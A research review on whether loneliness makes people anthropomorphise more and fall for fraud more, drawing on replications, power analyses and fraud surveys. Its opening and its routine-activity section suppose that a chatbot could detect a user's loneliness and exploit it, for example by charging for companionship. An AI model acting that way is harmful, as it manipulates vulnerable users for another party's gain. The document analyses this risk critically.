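# Loneliness, anthropomorphism and fraud susceptibility: what the evidence means for AI systems

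## Loneliness, anthropomorphism and fraud susceptibility: meanings and measures

Loneliness is the distressing feeling of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1970s, largely for its effects on health and mood. Two lines of that research bear on AI systems. Some researchers argue that lonely people are more prone to anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings, intentions or free will to something that is not human. Others argue that lonely people lose money to fraud more easily. Together, these claims suggest that a chatbot that can detect a user's loneliness from a conversation might exploit that user, meaning use their weakness to get them to do something that harms them and serves another party.

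The argument breaks into five claims that researchers can test separately:

1. Lonely people anthropomorphise more than other people do.
2. Fraudsters and other persuaders succeed more easily with lonely people.
3. People who see a machine as human trust it more and comply with it more.
4. AI systems can tell which users are lonely.
5. Something in the training of AI systems, or in the business of the companies that run them, gives the systems reason to use that knowledge.

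The claim about trust and compliance links research on how people see machines to research on fraud. It grew out of the same research programme as the claim about loneliness and anthropomorphism. *Who Sees Human?* (Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, 2010) presents the tendency to anthropomorphise as a predictor of how much a person trusts an agent. *Social Cognition Unbound* (2010), by the same three psychologists, links seeing an agent as humanlike to whether that agent can exert social influence. However, a person who trusts a machine won't necessarily obey it, let alone send it money.

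A system could harm a lonely user even if not all five claims were true. For example, it could exploit a user who knows it is a program by offering company and then charging for it. Lonely people could also anthropomorphise more on average, and fall for fraud more on average, without the same lonely people doing both. Those two averages therefore don't establish the vulnerability profile that people who worry about lonely users often have in mind, which is a set of traits said to occur together and to make a person easier to exploit.

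### Loneliness and its scales

Social isolation means having few contacts or living alone, however one feels about it. It overlaps with loneliness less than one might expect. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) cites the sociologist Robert Weiss's case of a spouse who follows a partner through a series of job transfers and may be content in one town and lonely in the next, though the marriage and household are the same. The paper also reports that, in a national American sample, marital status, living arrangements and similar indicators each accounted for no more than 5% of the variation in loneliness scores.

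The standard measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its revised version has 20 statements, such as "There is no one I can turn to", and respondents rate how often each applies to them. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, a review of the eight most common scales, found that 64% of the studies in its database used some form of the UCLA scale. Twenty items are too many for a telephone interview, so Hughes and colleagues cut the scale to three questions. Interviewers ask how often respondents feel that they lack companionship, how often they feel left out, and how often they feel isolated from others. "Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so totals range from 3 to 9. In a sample that answered both versions, the short scale correlated with the long one at 0.82. None of the three questions contains the word "lonely", so respondents don't have to describe themselves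 that way.

Scores on the full scale are fairly stable (people's answers a year apart correlate at 0.73), and psychologists usually treat loneliness as a trait, meaning that each person has a typical level and varies around it as circumstances change. Surveys mostly measure that typical level. Laboratory experiments that make volunteers feel lonely for a few minutes induce a more temporary state, which may not have the same effects as the trait.

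Fraud researchers do not all measure loneliness with the UCLA questions. *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* (Han, Barnes and colleagues, 2021) used five statements adapted from the de Jong-Gierveld scale. One is "I miss having a really good friend". Another is "I experience a general sense of emptiness", which a depressed person with plenty of friends might also endorse.

### A scale of anthropomorphism

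The usual measure of anthropomorphism is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley introduced in *Who Sees Human?*. The HRI Scale Database (2025), a collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, reproduces its 15 items in *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)*. Five of the items are about animals. A typical item is "To what extent does the average computer have a mind of its own?" Others are about whether a car has free will, a television set experiences emotions or the ocean has consciousness. Every item is about one of five mental capacities: free will, intentions, emotions, consciousness or a mind of one's own, so giving a machine a human name or shape does not count as anthropomorphism on this measure.

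Only five of the questionnaire's 15 items are about technology, and none is about anything that converses. Another five are about the wind, the sea, mountains, trees and the environment, and the rest are about animals. Somebody who feels that nature is alive can therefore score high while regarding a chatbot as a mere tool. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) separates these attitudes, using "animism" for attributing life or spirit to things and "anthropomorphism" for attributing specifically human-like properties. The questionnaire also measures a general disposition, so researchers who want to know how human a person finds a particular chatbot at a particular time have to ask about that directly.

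### Susceptibility and victimisation

Scam susceptibility is a score on a questionnaire about attitudes and habits thought to make fraud more likely to succeed. Fraud victimisation means having lost out to a fraud, according to the person's own report or to records. Writers often conflate the two.

The susceptibility questionnaire that matters most here comes from the Rush Alzheimer's Disease Center in Chicago, whose researchers have given it to hundreds of older people. Respondents rate their agreement with five statements on a seven-point scale. The statements cover topics such as answering calls from unidentified callers, dealing with telemarketers, knowing that con artists target older adults, and being suspicious of offers that seem too good to be true, but they don't cover actual losses to fraud. Researchers reverse the scoring of three items so that a higher number always means more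 susceptibility, then average all five.

In *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults*, Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2020) gave people six written scam scenarios, including a sweepstake, an investment opportunity and a Medicare phishing attempt, and asked them to rate how credible each seemed from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 scores zero points, 2 to 4 scores one, and 5 or more scores two, for a total between 0 and 12. This comes closer to measuring credulity than the Rush questionnaire does, because the Rush score also reflects habits. For example, a lonely woman who answers every call because it might be her daughter scores higher on it, whether or not she believes what salesmen tell her.

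DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured victimisation in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* by asking older Americans whether, and how many times, they had paid, invested or donated money in response to five kinds of fraud in the past 12 months. They counted cautiously, recording "ten or more times" as ten and "don't remember" as one. They also had a sample that did not depend on memory, identified from the return addresses on envelopes that US postal inspectors had intercepted on their way to fraudsters. Most studies have only self-reports, which miss people who never noticed the fraud or are too ashamed to mention it.

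Measures of fraud susceptibility and victimization can differ for reasons unrelated to the victim's psychology. Han and colleagues point out that a group may suffer more fraud because scammers target it more aggressively. Conversely, a very gullible person will lose nothing if no scammer contacts them.

### The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On Seeing Human*, name three causes to explain why people anthropomorphise at some times and not at others.

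One factor in the theory is elicited agent knowledge, the knowledge about humans that people have available. People know what it is like to be a person and know a good deal about other people, and they draw on this knowledge to reason about things whose inner workings they cannot see. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, describes this as the same kind of inference people use to guess each other's thoughts. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026), which applies the theory to animated AI characters, explains that human-like appearance, behaviour and manner of expression make this knowledge easier to access.

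One motive in the theory is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict. A laptop that freezes for no visible reason is easier to deal with if its user thinks of it as sulking, because a mood explains what it did and hints at what it will do next. The other is sociality motivation, the wish for company. People short of human contact can make up some of the shortfall by finding a companion in a dog, a device or a god. Epley and colleagues (2008) tested this idea in experiments reported in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*.

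The theory counts the wish for company as one of three causes of anthropomorphism, so it predicts that lonely people will anthropomorphise more, other things being equal. With chatbots, other things are seldom equal, because fluent language also has an effect. Until recently only people could hold a varied conversation, and Freire and colleagues argue that fluent language therefore invites users to infer a mind even when they know they are talking to a computer. Users did so with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with very simple rules, and the habit of reading more understanding into a program than its workings justify is still called the ELIZA effect. The theory does not settle how loneliness combines with the human cues of a modern system. Perhaps the cues are so strong that lonely and contented users see much the same thing in it, or they might affect lonely users more and widen the gap.

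The theory also does not predict whether the human traits people attribute to a machine will be likeable. Someone who believes that a printer is spiteful is anthropomorphising it, and trusts it less as a result.

### Loneliness as watchfulness for threat

John Cacioppo, one of the three psychologists behind that theory, also developed an influential account of loneliness, which suggests that it makes people more suspicious of one another. Cacioppo and Hawkley (2009), in *Perceived Social Isolation and Cognition*, compare loneliness to physical pain. They argue that loneliness evolved to prompt people to repair their ties to others, much as pain prompts them to protect the body. But someone at the edge of the group was also in danger, so loneliness also puts the brain on alert for social threats.

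Loneliness then reinforces itself. The lonely person watches more closely for signs of hostility or rejection, and reads more of them into what others do. They expect worse of other people and remember bad encounters more readily. They then behave coldly or defensively, and others respond in kind, which confirms the expectation. Cacioppo and Hawkley call such behaviour "self-protective and paradoxically self-defeating", since it drives away the people whose company the lonely person wants. Stephanie Cacioppo, speaking to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, described lonely people as having both an explicit desire to reconnect and an implicit hypervigilance for threats.

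The two theories make opposite predictions about fraud. A fraudster is typically a stranger who lies about what they want. If the wish for company dominates, lonely people have more to gain from a stranger's friendliness and a stronger motive to believe in it. If watchfulness dominates, lonely people should be the most likely to suspect fraud, and they do tend to form more negative impressions of others. Both theories may well be true, because one concerns what people want and the other what they look out for. Cacioppo and Hawkley themselves list both sensitivity to threat and heightened anthropomorphism among the correlates of loneliness. The disagreement is about whether the wish for company or watchfulness governs behaviour when a stranger gets in touch.

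How well watchfulness protects a lonely person may depend on the fraud. It should be most useful against a cold call, which is over in minutes. It may be much less useful against a romance-baiting scam, in which the fraudster builds a friendship or romance over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment, and so has time to pass every test a wary person sets. Watchfulness may also depend on whether the lonely person is talking to a human or a machine. A chatbot cannot snub anyone the way a person can, so a lonely user might relax with it more than with any person. But a user who comes to see the chatbot as fully human might start to watch it for signs of rejection too, and anthropomorphism would then restore the wariness.

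Loneliness could also make people more susceptible to fraud even when they don't trust the fraudster. Cacioppo and Hawkley argue that loneliness weakens self-regulation, the capacity to hold back a first impulse. A lonely person could therefore be suspicious of a caller and still fail to hang up.

If lonely people remember more of their bad encounters, they may report more frauds in surveys than other people who experienced just as many. Self-reported victimisation would then rise with loneliness even if actual victimisation did not.

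### Routine activity theory

Criminologists focus on opportunity. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979 to explain patterns of crime in the United States, and fraud researchers have since adopted it. In the version that DeLiema and colleagues use, a crime becomes likely when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A suitable target is valuable, visible, accessible and vulnerable. Guardians of property include witnesses, locks and alarms, while the guardian against fraud is more often a daughter who checks the bank statements or a friend who says the offer sounds wrong.

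On this theory, loneliness makes a person a more suitable target because a scammer can offer to relieve it, while isolation removes the guardians. Either can occur without the other, as with a lonely widower who is guarded by a large, attentive family, or a contented recluse who has no guardians. A study that measures only one therefore cannot show which of them matters. Scammers seem to understand the role of guardians, since they commonly persuade victims to keep the relationship secret and to lie to the bank about what a payment is for.

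The theory also covers exposure: people who enter sweepstakes, read every piece of junk mail and answer calls from unknown numbers come into contact with more offenders. DeLiema and colleagues count answering such calls as a risky routine activity, while the Rush questionnaire counts it as part of scam susceptibility. Because the same habit is treated as a cause in one case and as part of the outcome in the other, a correlation between loneliness and either score may partly reflect differences in who answers these calls.

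The theory does not specify who the offender is when it is applied to AI systems. The offender can be a human fraudster who uses a chatbot as a tool. If no fraudster is involved, the motive has to come from what the system's training rewards or from what its owner earns. Guardians are scarce in either case, because people usually talk in private with a companion chatbot (an AI system designed or used for an ongoing friendly or romantic relationship), and the company that runs it may be the only other party able to notice that something is wrong.

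## Experiments on loneliness and anthropomorphism

Most experiments on whether lonely people anthropomorphise more have asked volunteers to judge gadgets, pets, gods, doll-like faces and pictures of robots, not chatbots. The best known are three studies that Epley, Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo published in 2008 in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*. Papers on AI, such as *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, still cite them as having answered the question. But in 2024 a replication with 885 people found little or no link between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism. That result matters here because people who turn to a chatbot for company month after month are more likely to have chronic loneliness than the brief loneliness felt in a laboratory experiment.

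### Gadgets, gods and pets

In the first of the 2008 studies, volunteers answered three questions about their loneliness and then rated gadgets on humanlike traits such as free will. One gadget was an alarm clock that moves away so that the sleeper has to get up to stop it. Lonelier volunteers rated the gadgets as more humanlike. The sample was 20 people, according to a review by the psychologist John Protzko in *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* (ed. Chambers, 2022). In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, which is large for personality research.

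A correlation also leaves the direction of cause open. Loneliness might lead people to find company in gadgets, but people absorbed in gadgets might also neglect their friends. In the other two studies, Epley and colleagues therefore made volunteers feel lonely and looked at what changed. One method was a false forecast. Volunteers filled in a personality questionnaire, and the researchers randomly told some that their answers pointed to a lonely future and others that they could expect lasting relationships. In the second study, volunteers who had been led to feel disconnected reported stronger belief in supernatural beings, and in the third, they described pets in more humanlike terms.

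News of a lonely future is also depressing, and low mood alone might change how volunteers answer many kinds of questions. In the third study, Epley and colleagues therefore tested whether other bad feelings had the same effect. They concluded that negative feelings in general did not explain the results, so the wish for company remained the better explanation.

They also distinguished seeking company from attributing a mind to something. A lonely man may spend more time with his dog without thinking any differently about it. Mind Hacks' *Solitude conjures imaginary companions* (2010) quotes the psychologists' claim that disconnection also changes how people represent the dog. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* reviews work that fits this claim, in which people who felt more disconnected described pets as more thoughtful, considerate and sympathetic. The evidence on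 religion is harder to interpret. Someone who believes in God more firmly after a gloomy forecast has not necessarily attributed human traits to anything new, because believers already think of God as having a mind. They may also turn to religion for comfort.

### Faces between doll and human

Powers, Worsham and colleagues (2014), in *Social Connection Modulates Perceptions of Animacy*, tested something closer to perception. They blended photographs of dolls and statues with photographs of similar human faces, in nine steps from wholly inanimate to wholly human. With ten different faces this made 90 images, and students sorted each one as animate or inanimate. For each student the researchers then fitted a curve to the proportion of "animate" answers:

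P(c) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)(1 − e^(−(c/α)^β))

Here c is how human the image is, β is how steeply the curve rises, and γ and λ allow for answers that never quite reach 0% or 100%. The threshold, α, is the value of c at which a student calls about 63% of faces animate when γ and λ are zero, since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. A student with a lower threshold sees life in faces that are less human. The average threshold was 68.9% human.

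The 29 students in the first study also filled in the Need to Belong Scale, which has items such as "I want other people to accept me". Students with a stronger need to belong had lower thresholds, with a correlation of −0.37 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to −0.01, which only just excludes zero. When Powers and colleagues instead used the point at which a face is equally likely to get either answer, the correlation was −0.36 and the interval just included zero. The scale also measures how much people want to be accepted, not how lonely they are, and somebody with a full social life can still strongly want acceptance.

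In the second study, 42 students received false forecasts about their future relationships. Those told to expect a lonely future began to see life in faces that were 66.1% human, compared with 73.2% for those told to expect lasting relationships. The difference of 7.1 percentage points, with an interval from 2 to 13, is a large effect (0.83 standard deviations). There was no neutral group, so the happy forecast may have raised the threshold as much as the lonely one lowered it. Powers and colleagues also excluded five students who never reached a threshold, the ones least willing to see life in the faces, and do not report which forecast they had received. If most had received the lonely one, the published difference is too large.

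This experiment controls for mood less well than the 2008 work. The students given the lonely forecast were in a somewhat worse mood, and there was no comparison group that felt bad for another reason. Powers and colleagues rely on earlier experiments with the same forecasts, in which mood did not account for the effects.

Even if the effect is as large as it looks, loneliness shifted only a borderline judgement. Both groups called a face alive only once it was about two-thirds human. Loneliness did not make anyone mistake a doll for a person, and chatbot users generally know that they are using software.

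### Thinking of someone close

Jennifer Bartz of McGill University led the first large replication, *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016). Her team studied 178 people and again found that lonelier participants anthropomorphised more. They also tested whether thinking about a close relationship reduces anthropomorphism. Some participants thought about a close, supportive relationship and others about an acquaintance, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism*. Those who thought about someone close anthropomorphised less afterwards. Both groups thought about a person, so the difference must come from closeness and not from thinking about people in general.

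This is useful evidence that a need for connection helps cause anthropomorphism. It is weaker evidence that lonely people are unusual, because a pleasant reminder might also lower anthropomorphism in people who were never lonely.

Bartz's team also measured attachment anxiety, which combines a craving for closeness with a fear of abandonment and a constant watch for social cues. Attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, while attachment avoidance (discomfort with closeness) was unrelated to anthropomorphism. Together with the Need to Belong result, this suggests that anthropomorphism depends on how badly people want closeness, and loneliness may be only a rough stand-in for that. A widower who has stopped looking for company scores high on loneliness but may crave closeness much less than an anxious newlywed does. Attachment anxiety also includes the watchfulness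 for rejection that Cacioppo and Hawkley describe in lonely people, so in these data watchfulness went along with more anthropomorphism, not less.

### The 2024 Registered Report

*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these tests. The final sample, after exclusions, was 885 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The paper is a Registered Report, so reviewers approved the hypotheses and the analysis before the researchers collected any data. This prevents researchers from picking the analysis that gives the result they want, and the paper is published even if the result is disappointing.

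The team built on the set-up of the 2008 gadget study, but asked the same people about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, and correlated loneliness with all three. They describe the support for the original finding as "weak-to-no". Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls the result a non-replication. With a sample of 885, the margin of error for a small correlation is about 0.07 in either direction, so an estimate of 0.05, for example, would be compatible with true values from slightly below zero to about 0.12.

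Two other relationships did appear in the same data. People who felt they could control a gadget anthropomorphised it less. The three-factor theory predicts this, because it holds that the wish to understand and predict things leads people to anthropomorphise them. People who believed in free will believed more in supernatural beings and saw them as more humanlike. Protzko had warned about this second relationship when he reviewed the plan. One item in the anthropomorphism measure is whether the thing has free will, and people who believe in free will may say yes for almost anything.

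The replication plan that Protzko reviewed added attention checks and used a longer loneliness scale that included the original three questions. It also randomized the order of the questionnaires, whereas everyone in the original study answered the loneliness questions first. Protzko thought these changes improved the study. The change of order could matter, though, because describing how alone they are may put people in a different frame of mind before they answer questions about the gadgets. If so, part of the 2008 correlation might reflect loneliness caused by the questionnaire itself.

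### What the sample sizes imply

Power is the chance that a study finds a statistically significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. For a correlation r in a sample of n people, a standard approximation uses Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For 80% power at the usual 5% level, the transformed correlation must be 2.80 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). A study of 178 people therefore has 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.21 (2.80/√175 = 0.212 before converting back). With 885 people, the correlation is 0.09 (2.80/√882 = 0.094).

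| Study | People | Smallest significant correlation | Correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets, 2008 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Faces, 2014 | 29 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Replication, 2016 | 178 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Registered Report, 2024 | 885 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The 2024 study would almost certainly have detected a true correlation of 0.21. Its chance of detecting a correlation was more than 99% at 0.15, about 85% at 0.10, and only one in three at 0.05. So the true correlation, measured with these questionnaires among similar people, is probably around 0.1 or lower. It may be zero, but the study cannot establish that.

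Small samples can also inflate the estimates that get published. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 20 people gets a significant positive result about 6% of the time, and its estimate is then at least 0.44, more than four times too high. Journals have tended to publish significant results, so readers see these inflated estimates and not the nonsignificant ones.

The 2016 and 2024 results are less contradictory than their titles suggest. If the smaller study had found a correlation of 0.15, about the minimum for significance with 178 people, and the larger one had found 0.05, chance could easily explain the difference. If the 2024 study counts as a miss, a success with 178 people and a miss with 885 are most likely to occur together when the true correlation is about 0.06, but even then they do so only about 7% of the time. Chance alone is therefore a weak explanation, and selective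 publication or a real difference between the studies probably contributed.

With a correlation of this size, knowing that a user is lonely would barely improve a chatbot operator's guess about whether that user sees the chatbot as human. If both traits are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.09, the lonelier of two randomly chosen people is also the one who anthropomorphises more 53% of the time. With a correlation of 0.21, the figure is 57%.

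### Why the results conflict

The 2024 study measured chronic loneliness and did not try to induce it, so its result does not refute the false-forecast experiments. Temporary loneliness might well have effects that chronic loneliness lacks. But the 2016 study found a link using an ordinary loneliness questionnaire, so this distinction cannot explain why the 2016 and 2024 results disagree. The experiments on induced loneliness also have problems. Chambers describes the later evidence as mixed, particularly on whether the interventions work.

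*Germ-Free Robotic Friends* (Penner and Eyssel, 2022) reports an experiment from spring 2020 in which 138 people in Germany wrote about being socially excluded, about a pleasant time with someone close, or about what they had done the day before. They then looked at a picture of NAO, a small humanoid robot, and imagined talking to it. An earlier experiment by Eyssel and Reich had found that people who recalled loneliness or exclusion attributed more mind to a robot. In the 2022 study, people who wrote about exclusion felt more excluded than the control group by two standard deviations, but there was no detectable difference in how warm they thought the robot was, or how able to plan or to feel. Penner and Eyssel suggest that recalling a past exclusion is too mild a manipulation, and that people may not reach out to a robot they do not expect to meet.

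The same participants also reported their current loneliness and how lonely they had been before the pandemic. Those whose loneliness had risen most thought the robot more capable of planning and thinking (a correlation of 0.22). Those who had already been lonely before the pandemic saw it as less warm (−0.20) and wanted a shorter conversation with it. This is the most direct sign that recent and long-standing loneliness work differently, and it fits the idea that chronically lonely people expect little from any new acquaintance, including a robot. But the evidence is tentative, because Penner and Eyssel ran dozens of exploratory correlations, some of which would be significant by chance, and participants had to remember how lonely they had been before lockdown. Recent loneliness was also unrelated to whether people thought the robot could feel, although people looking for companionship would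 be expected to see feelings in it.

Another possible explanation is that paid online participants click through questionnaires quickly. Careless answers add noise, which pushes correlations towards zero. However, the 2024 data did show the links with control and free will, so participants were reading at least some of the questions, and noise cannot be the full explanation.

The gadgets were old as well. An alarm clock that runs away was a novelty in 2008 but may have seemed quaint by the 2020s. *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* accepts that this might have contributed to the weak result, but points out that critics call old materials outdated when a replication finds nothing, and say that a study with updated materials is no longer a replication. The study's design partly answers the concern, because the result was also weak for dogs and gods, which have not become dated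 since 2008.

A more serious problem is the measurement of anthropomorphism. The replication team report that many people gave the lowest available rating (floor responses), which makes differences between people hard to detect. Protzko also noticed the low scores. The original article did not give the average gadget ratings, so it is impossible to tell whether the scores were lower than in 2008. The different measures also barely correlated with one another, so seeing a mind in a gadget, seeing one in a pet and believing in angels may be three separate tendencies.

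Unreliable measures shrink correlations. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the loneliness scale had a reliability of 0.8 and the anthropomorphism measure 0.5 (illustrative figures), a true correlation of 0.15 would appear as about 0.09. The 2024 result therefore puts a tight limit on the correlation between scores on these questionnaires, but a looser one on the correlation between the underlying traits.

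Small early samples, selective publication and weak measures together explain most of the conflict between the studies. Chronic loneliness may still have some effect, but it is probably smaller than the 2008 gadget study needed to reach significance. The replication team ask for further tests with properly validated measures, and for meta-analyses of how choices such as the age of the gadgets affect results.

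### Robots in the United States and China

Robots are more like chatbots than alarm clocks are, but the results for them are no more consistent. Earlier work had found that lonely people were more likely to see human qualities in gadgets, animals and robotic heads, but the evidence on social robots was mixed. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (Jung and Hahn, 2023) found that the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism depends on the robot's appearance.

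Culture may matter even more than appearance. Dang and Liu compared the link in the United States and China, and NextShark's *Socially connected people are likelier to see robots as having human traits* reports their conclusion that lonely people in the West are "more likely to anthropomorphize robots". Hedrih's (2023) *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* describes three further studies by the same researchers in China. Contrary to the theory, people who felt more connected to others saw more humanity in robots, especially if they were genuinely interested in them. Dang and Liu think this interest explains the pattern, because people who feel secure in their relationships have curiosity to spare for robots. To test this, they falsely told some participants that they had a high genuine interest in robots, and those participants then anthropomorphised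 robots more. Nobody in these studies interacted with a robot, so the answers may partly reflect general attitudes to technology.

If curiosity and the wish for company both lead people to anthropomorphise, their opposite links with loneliness can cancel out in an average. Anthropomorphism would go with less loneliness in a country where robots mostly arouse curiosity, and with more loneliness in one where people think of robots as substitute friends. But the 2024 replication used only Americans, so differences between countries cannot explain why its result was so weak.

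Curiosity might also help to explain the results of a survey of 217 adults in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*. With age, sex and autistic traits taken into account, lonelier adults reported more current anthropomorphism (a standardised coefficient of 0.21). But adults with more social ties also scored higher on the questionnaire as a whole (0.29), mostly because they remembered more anthropomorphism from childhood. Because loneliness and isolation had opposite associations with anthropomorphism in this sample, a company that used short contact lists to predict which customers would see its chatbot as human could pick the wrong ones.

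## Surveys and cohort studies of loneliness and fraud

Loneliness is more consistently associated with fraud than with anthropomorphism. In surveys from the United States, Israel and Japan, lonelier people report more fraud or score higher on questionnaires measuring vulnerability to it. But almost all of this evidence is self-reported. When researchers compared one survey with postal records, loneliness predicted the frauds that people reported but not the ones that inspectors had observed.

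### How common fraud is

Estimates of how many older Americans fall victim to fraud depend heavily on the question asked. The Health and Retirement Study, a national survey that has interviewed older Americans every two years since 1992, asks whether they have been a victim of fraud in the past five years. The share answering yes rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022, as Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues report in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (2026). A meta-analysis that DeLiema and colleagues cite puts the rate at 5.4% in a single year, which suggests that the five-year question misses many cases. Sur, DeLiema and Brown's *Contextual and Social Predictors of Scam Susceptibility and Fraud Victimization* cites higher figures from a Federal Trade Commission survey, in which nearly 12% of Americans aged 65 to 74, and 8% of those aged 75 or over,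 said they had been victims of a scam in 2017.

The Health and Retirement Study does not define fraud for its respondents. Some may count failed attempts, and others may leave out losses that embarrass them, so its fraud figure could be too high or too low.

Many researchers study financial exploitation, which is broader than fraud because it includes theft by relatives. *Examining Health and Wealth Correlates of Perceived Financial Vulnerability* cites a survey in which 5.2% of older adults had been financially exploited in the past year, and relatives taking money accounted for 60% of the cases. Several of the vulnerability scales used in this research cover both fraud and theft by relatives, so a person may score high either because a relative takes their money or because they are easily deceived.

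### Reported and recorded mail fraud

DeLiema and colleagues surveyed people at addresses from which someone had posted money to a fraudster. Many had done so repeatedly, as the postal inspectors' first list had 16,903 usable entries from 2,857 addresses, or almost six per address. The researchers eventually wrote to 4,081 households, and 934 replied. The main analysis covers 823 respondents aged 60 or over, who reported an average of 7.6 frauds in the past year.

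The researchers averaged the three UCLA questions into a loneliness score from 1 to 3. Each additional point was associated with 46% more reported frauds (95% confidence interval 28% to 67%), so someone who answered "often" to all three questions would report about twice as many frauds as someone who answered "hardly ever" (1.46² ≈ 2.1). Loneliness was about as strongly linked to reported fraud as risky habits such as entering sweepstakes and answering unknown callers, where each point on a four-point scale was associated with 44% more frauds. These percentages are approximate because the analysis used logarithms and about a third of respondents had reported no fraud.

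The link with loneliness remained after the researchers adjusted for those habits, so it does not seem to arise only because lonely people answer the phone more. But the items used to measure the habits were only weakly related to one another (a reliability of 0.39), and adjusting for a poorly measured habit removes only part of its influence.

Only 12% of respondents reported an impostor who posed as a relative, friend or romantic partner, while half reported a prize, sweepstake or grant scam. Most of these frauds did not directly offer company. DeLiema and colleagues argue that prize and investment fraudsters also exploit loneliness by making their targets feel special and needed.

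Social contact gave no detectable protection. People who lived with others reported 2% more frauds than people who lived alone, with an interval from 18% fewer to 26% more. More frequent contact with friends and family was associated with 6% fewer frauds, a difference that could also be due to chance. Asking trusted people for financial advice was associated with slightly more fraud, although victims may start asking only after they have lost money. These results count against the claim in routine activity theory that company protects people from fraud. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that company may not help because victims keep the offers secret or sometimes hear about them from friends. However, the analysis adjusted for loneliness, which would hide any protection that contact gives by making people less lonely.

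Everyone in the sample lived at an address from which someone had already responded to a scam, so the survey compares frequent victims with occasional ones. It cannot show whether loneliness makes people more likely to be defrauded for the first time.

In *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared survey answers with the incidents of mail fraud that postal inspectors had observed at the same addresses in 2022 and 2023. Buying lottery tickets and willingness to take financial risks predicted both reported and observed incidents. Loneliness predicted only reported incidents, while having less social contact and being a woman predicted only observed ones.

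The records and the survey differ in scope as well as accuracy. The records cover only mail fraud, and only the envelopes that inspectors intercepted, while the survey asked about five types of fraud through any channel. Lonely people might lose more to telephone fraud, which the records would miss. The 46% may also partly reflect lonely people remembering bad encounters more readily. A link that is not statistically significant could still exist. Even so, the two sources together give weaker evidence that loneliness is linked to fraud, and stronger evidence that isolation is, than the survey does alone.

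Under-reporting was common in this sample, since 36% of respondents said that they had experienced no fraud in the past year. Some of them may have been right, because another member of the household could have posted the money, or it could have been posted more than a year before the survey. The inspectors began collecting addresses in July 2021, and the survey ran in 2023. The other respondents had presumably experienced frauds that they did not report in the survey.

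### Depression and unmet social needs

Peter Lichtenberg of Wayne State University has used the Health and Retirement Study to look for psychological causes of falling victim to fraud. His 2013 analysis found that 14% of people with the most depression and the least fulfilled social needs had been defrauded, against 4% of older people overall. This comparison is often quoted, and Squared Away, a personal finance blog, reported it as *Loneliest Seniors Vulnerable to Fraud*. The questions on social needs asked whether people had someone to turn to and felt appreciated, so they come close to measuring loneliness. But the people in the high-risk group were also depressed, and the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed.

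The follow-up study *Psychological and Functional Vulnerability Predicts Fraud Cases in Older Adults* (Lichtenberg and Sugarman, 2016) had the advantage of measuring people's state of mind before the fraud. Over four years, 4.3% of the sample became new fraud cases. The most psychologically vulnerable people were more than twice as likely as others to become victims. Depression, more education and being younger within this older age group all predicted new cases. Better-educated people may have more money to invest, or may be readier to recognise and report fraud.

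### Loneliness and living alone in Japan

Fraudsters do not contact everyone equally, which is a problem for most of this research. *Social isolation, loneliness, and general trust as risk factors for special fraud* (Harada and Tsuchiya, 2025), a Japanese study, addresses this by comparing 65 victims of grandparent scams with 71 people who had detected one. In these scams, the caller poses as a grandchild or other relative who urgently needs money. Fraudsters had reached both groups, so unequal exposure cannot easily explain the differences between them. Victims were lonelier, had fewer people with whom they went to local events, and trusted people more in general. Lonely people tend to be less trusting, so loneliness probably raised the risk through something other than trust, such as a stronger wish to hear from family.

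In a much larger survey, *Who Is Next?*, Kadoya, Khan and colleagues (2021) asked 11,218 Japanese adults about fake bills, fake loan guarantees and fake refunds over the past three years. They also found a link with loneliness, with each step on a five-point loneliness question raising the odds of reporting one of these frauds by 22%. Unexpectedly, living with family roughly doubled the odds. The absolute differences were small. For example, 4.1% of people who felt lonely at least occasionally reported a fake bill, compared with 2.6% of the rest. Kadoya and colleagues also counted people as victims if they encountered a fraud but lost nothing, such as someone who threw away a fake bill, so the survey may show who encounters fraud more than who succumbs to it.

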